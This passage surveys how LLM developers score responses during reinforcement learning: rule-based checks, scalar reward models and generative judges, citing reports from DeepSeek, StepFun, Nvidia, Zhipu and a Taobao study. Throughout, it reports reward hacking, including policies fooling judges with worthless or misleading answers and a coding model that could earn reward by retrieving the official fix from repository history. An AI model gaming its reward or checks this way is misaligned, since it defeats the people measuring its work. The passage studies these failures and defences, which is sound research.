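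A judge's written reasons are also worth monitoring during training. Wang and colleagues found that the verdict-only judge used words such as "comprehensive" and "clear" more often, while the judge trained on human critiques more often wrote "incorrect" or "unrelated". A growing share of general praise is an easily measured warning that the judge may have stopped checking answers. A shift toward specific criticism is weaker evidence that it is checking them, since a judge rewarded for its reasons may learn to sound specific.

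A rule gives a narrower explanation than a judge does, but a more dependable one. A program that counts characters would reject the first advertisement because it has 119 characters and the limit is 100, and that comparison is the actual cause of the rejection. Anyone can repeat it and get the same result. The program would not detect that A never names the game unless somebody had written a check for that. One can also list BERTScore's word pairings exactly, but they don't show whether the output is right. The cosine between two whole-text embeddings gives even less detail.

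Developers can treat a judge's reason as a guess about its behaviour and test it. To find out whether o3-mini relied on B's heading, they could delete the heading, leave the advertisements unchanged and ask for the verdict several more times. They could also put the heading above advertisements that are too long. If the judge still prefers those advertisements and still cites the length limit, the developers have found a flaw that a policy could exploit.

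## What developers report from their own training

Most of the experiments so far trained policies with 8 billion parameters or fewer for at most a few hundred steps. Companies that release models train much larger policies, and several describe their rewards in technical reports. In 2025, these companies disagreed about whether a learned scorer was safe to use for reasoning tasks. In their 2026 reports, DeepSeek, Nvidia, StepFun and Zhipu report using fixed code for tasks where code can check the answer, and a generative judge for at least some of the other tasks.

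### The split in 2025

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of its R1 reasoning model, using only rule-based rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, including those that score individual steps, because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large training runs.

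That decision covered only reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in R1's last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained it on all kinds of tasks and added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. The survey's explanation is that this became feasible only once earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. Testing that explanation would require a training run with the stages in a different order.

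In the same year, Moonshot AI (Kimi k1.5) and ByteDance (Seed1.5-Thinking) reported that their judges became much more accurate when they reasoned before giving a verdict. This is consistent with DeepSeek's experience, since R1-Distill-Verifier had also improved in static tests before a policy learned to fool it.

### Step 3.5 Flash

In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun describes in unusual detail the rewards it used to train a model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token. StepFun used rules to check logic puzzles and compliance with instructions, and ran the model's programs against test cases. For science and mathematics, gpt-oss-120b compared the model's answer with a reference answer.

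StepFun tested this last choice by training an internal model for 450 steps with either gpt-oss-120b or math-verify as the scorer. The model trained with the gpt-oss-120b judge scored 2.0% higher on average. The two scorers were 29 points apart on VerifyBench, so a large difference in static accuracy again led to a small difference between the trained models. The gain is still worth having, given that the whole stage of training on checkable tasks raised Step 3.5 Flash's own score by 3.2% on IMO-AnswerBench, a test of olympiad mathematics, and by 3.4% on the text questions of HLE, a very hard general exam.

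The 2.0% reflects more than better answer matching, because StepFun's prompt also asks the judge to assess the rest of the response. The judge first rejects responses that are incomplete or repetitive, or that lack a clear final answer. It then compares the answer with the reference and, if they agree, checks the working. A correct answer with an error in its reasoning gets no reward. The judge therefore accepts some answers that math-verify misses, but also rejects some that math-verify would accept. The reference answer helps little with checking the working, so this step is closer to judging without a reference, where judges make many more mistakes.

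The instruction to reject empty or repetitive responses should protect against the kind of worthless answers that the policy used to exploit R1-Distill-Verifier. However, on one dataset the policy exploited that judge only after training for about as long as StepFun's entire comparison, so an exploit of gpt-oss-120b could still have appeared with longer training. StepFun ran a separate test of its training algorithm for about 5,000 steps.

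#### Open-ended tasks

For tasks without a checkable answer, StepFun's judge compares each response with one fixed reference response. The judge outputs its reasoning, followed by its confidence that the new response is better. A program converts this confidence into a win rate, which is used as the reward. StepFun samples eight responses to each of 512 prompts at a time, which requires 4,096 comparisons.

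The judge's confidence score includes a length penalty to stop responses from getting longer during training. Responses with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language receive no reward.

When StepFun's policy writes a research report, a judge marks each rubric criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. StepFun found that "partly satisfied" marks often did not match experts' preferences, so it converts the three marks into a binary reward. The judges in the Scale AI experiments had similar trouble with partly satisfied criteria.

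#### MetaRM

StepFun trains the pairwise judge on responses with known preferences. During this training, a second model called MetaRM looks for right preferences that rest on flawed logic and reduces the judge's reward when it finds them. This is the problem that Lai and colleagues call spurious correctness, and the remedy resembles R-Align. (DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model has a similar name but a different job.)

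In tests over 200 training steps on an internal model, the judge with MetaRM did 0.5% to 3% better than the plain judge on every benchmark. A gain on every benchmark is less likely to be luck than a gain on one or two. But StepFun doesn't name the benchmarks or make clear whether the results are for the judge itself or a policy trained against it. The result gives R-Align some support from a second group, though StepFun doesn't give enough detail to compare the size of the effect.

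### A judge and a scalar model at Taobao

In *SHE*, Jiao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared a generative judge with a scalar reward model while training a 42-billion-parameter policy for Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. The policy rates a product's relevance to a search query as bad, middling or good. It works in five steps: interpreting the query, interpreting the product, comparing their categories, comparing their attributes and giving the rating.

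A judge with 13 billion parameters scores the first two steps, because an interpretation of a query has no single correct wording. The last three steps can be scored against human labels. The judge agreed with human labels in about 86% to 90% of cases, depending on the step. Each of the first four steps is worth 0.2 points and the final rating is worth 1.0, so the judge controls only 0.4 of a possible 1.8 points. A policy that earned full marks by exploiting the judge's errors would still need the right final rating to earn most of the reward.

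An appendix gives the comparison with a scalar model on about 13,000 examples from the live site. It uses macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each rating and averages the results across ratings.

| Reward | Macro F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a reward model | 77.04 | – |
| With a scalar reward model | 77.31 | +0.27 |
| With a generative judge | 77.66 | +0.62 |

The judge's lead over the scalar model is 0.35 points. For a simple percentage near 77, the standard error on 13,000 examples is about 0.37 points. That overstates the uncertainty of the comparison, because all three policies rated the same examples and must have agreed on most of them. If exactly one of two policies is right on a share $d$ of $n$ examples, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is roughly

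$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If we assume $d$ is 10%, this comes to 0.28 points. The judge's lead over the scalar model would then be about 1.3 standard errors, and its lead over plain GRPO about 2.2. Macro F1 is probably noisier than accuracy because it gives a rare rating as much weight as a common one. Training the same policy again would also change the scores somewhat, and the table has only one score per reward. The results suggest that the judge helped, but they are weak evidence that it helped more than the scalar model.

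A larger test, with 21,616 labelled examples, compared the judge's scores with human labels as a training signal. When the judge alone scored the intermediate steps and each step received its own credit, macro F1 rose from 64.95 to 65.76. Using human labels for the category and attribute steps raised it only slightly more, to 66.03. Training with the full method took about 1.5 times the resources.

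Human raters preferred the new system's search results, but orders and sales fell slightly when Taobao first deployed it. Jiao and colleagues traced the decline to an earlier stage of the search engine, which was supplying relevant products that sold poorly. After they changed that stage, the new system produced 1.26% more orders than the old one in a four-day test on 4% of the traffic. The test measured all the changes together, so it is weak evidence about the judge. But the first deployment shows that an accurate relevance reward can still leave out something the company cares about.

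### From scalar models to judges at DeepSeek and Nvidia

DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company has replaced scalar reward models with a generative judge that follows rubrics. The policy itself is the judge, so one network writes the responses and grades them, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both.

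DeepSeek's researchers credit this design with scoring robustly and needing few human labels, but they don't compare it with a separate judge. One advantage may be that the judge improves along with the policy, whereas a fixed judge can fall behind. But a model that makes a mistake because of a false belief will probably still hold that belief when it grades the result, so it may miss the mistake.

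Nvidia has repeatedly strengthened its judge, according to its reports. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it chose a generative judge over a scalar model because earlier studies had found that generative judges generalise better and reduce reward hacking. It used GRPO to train a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge, and the model's scores on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal test rose steadily.

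Those are static tests, and a controlled experiment from October 2026 suggests caution about them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares policies trained against specially trained judges and off-the-shelf ones, all with 4 billion parameters. When the judges reasoned before answering, the policy trained against the specially trained judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained against the off-the-shelf judge was at 542. When the judges gave only an answer, the policy trained against the specially trained judge stayed ahead throughout. A separate experiment with successive versions of one judge found that the most accurate version was not necessarily the best source of rewards.

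By June 2026, Nvidia had seen policies exploit the reward model in its own training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that they do so more as they become more capable, particularly when the reward model is smaller or weaker. It says that judges that reason help, but that "substantial failure cases still remain". The paper gives no figures, but its account matches the experiments of Liu and colleagues, in which policies learned to mislead even reasoning judges.

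Nvidia responded by building a larger judge from Ultra itself. The judge compares two responses and can follow written principles. After each round of training, the researchers look for the policy's weaknesses on internal chat benchmarks and collect data to address them. They can also change the principles without retraining the judge.

Rule-based rewards also need protection against cheating. Nvidia rewards its software engineering model when a repair passes hidden tests, and the model could earn that reward by finding the official repair in the project's later history. Nvidia therefore deletes that history from the model's working copy and blocks commands that could download it again.

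### How the 2026 reports compare

Zhipu combines rules, scalar reward models and generative judges to score responses. *GLM-5* (2026) describes rules as precise but narrow, scalar models as efficient and consistent but easier to hack, and generative judges as harder to exploit but more variable. Zhipu also uses answers written by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose, formulaic responses.

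*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also from Nvidia, uses the same Qwen3 model as a judge to compare every pair of responses to a prompt. For a group of 16, the size used for Nemotron 3 Nano, that would take 120 judgements per prompt.

*AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on models that carry out tasks with software tools, describes a different hybrid, which uses a judge only when a rule fails to run, not whenever a rule rejects an answer. This fixes the false negatives that Xin found when a checker crashed or ran out of time, and it prevents the judge from mistakenly accepting wrong answers that the rule has properly rejected. But correct answers in an unexpected form stay rejected. The developers also found that computing generative rewards had become a main limit on training speed, so they start scoring each response as soon as it is complete.

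DeepSeek took a different approach in September with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), using standard training methods and concentrating on generating large numbers of checkable tasks, each with a reference solution and a reward. It attributes essentially all of the model's gains to better data and training environments. Making more tasks checkable reduces the need for a judge, at least where someone can write a reference solution.

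| Report | Task | Scorer | Reference | Safeguard | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5*, February | general requests | rules, scalar models and judges | expert answers as examples of style | several types of scorer | reasons without figures |
| *Step 3.5 Flash*, February | science and mathematics | gpt-oss-120b | reference answer | judge also checks the working | 2.0% over math-verify |
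| *Step 3.5 Flash*, February | open-ended requests | pairwise judge | one fixed response | length penalty, MetaRM | 0.5% to 3% from MetaRM |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, March | chat | pairwise judge | none | adjustment for length | recipe from an earlier model |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, June | tasks that are hard to verify | the policy itself | rubric | training in judging | claims without figures |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, June | chat | pairwise judge built from Ultra | none, but optional principles | larger judge, repeated checks | observed hacking, without figures |
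| *AgentOmnia*, July | tasks with software tools | rules, a judge with rubrics, or both | reference answer for rules | judge replaces a rule that fails to run | reasons for the design |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, September | generated checkable tasks | a reward built for each task | reference solution | filtering of tasks | gains credited to data and environments |

### What the reports can establish

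These reports are the best evidence that generative judges are practical in full-scale training. Nvidia scores 8,192 outputs per batch in Ultra's main training stage, and DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. The developers would have dropped a judge that was too slow or unstable for runs of this size.

Developers say much less about how a judge compares with the alternatives. StepFun gives figures for two of its choices, both from an internal model, while the other developers in the table mostly give reasons rather than figures. The released models' benchmark scores cannot isolate the judge's effect. DeepSeek and Nvidia, for example, each train more than ten specialised models and then teach a single model to imitate them, so the final scores combine the effect of the chat judge with that of the other specialists.

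Outsiders also can't repeat most of the work, because much of the training data and many of the internal tests are unpublished. The companies have a commercial interest in presenting their methods as successful, and they choose which experiments to publish. Admissions of problems deserve more weight because they go against this interest. For example, Nvidia reported that some reward hacking remained, and Taobao reported that it lost sales at first.

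Controlled comparisons are possible even with a large model. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) notes that most published recipes train on a mixture of datasets and so cannot show what each one adds. The paper instead trains a separate add-on to the same 120-billion-parameter model for each of five datasets, compares each result with the original model on identical tasks, and gives a 95% interval for every gain. The software engineering add-on, for example, raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%. A developer could compare scorers the same way by keeping the dataset fixed and changing only the reward.
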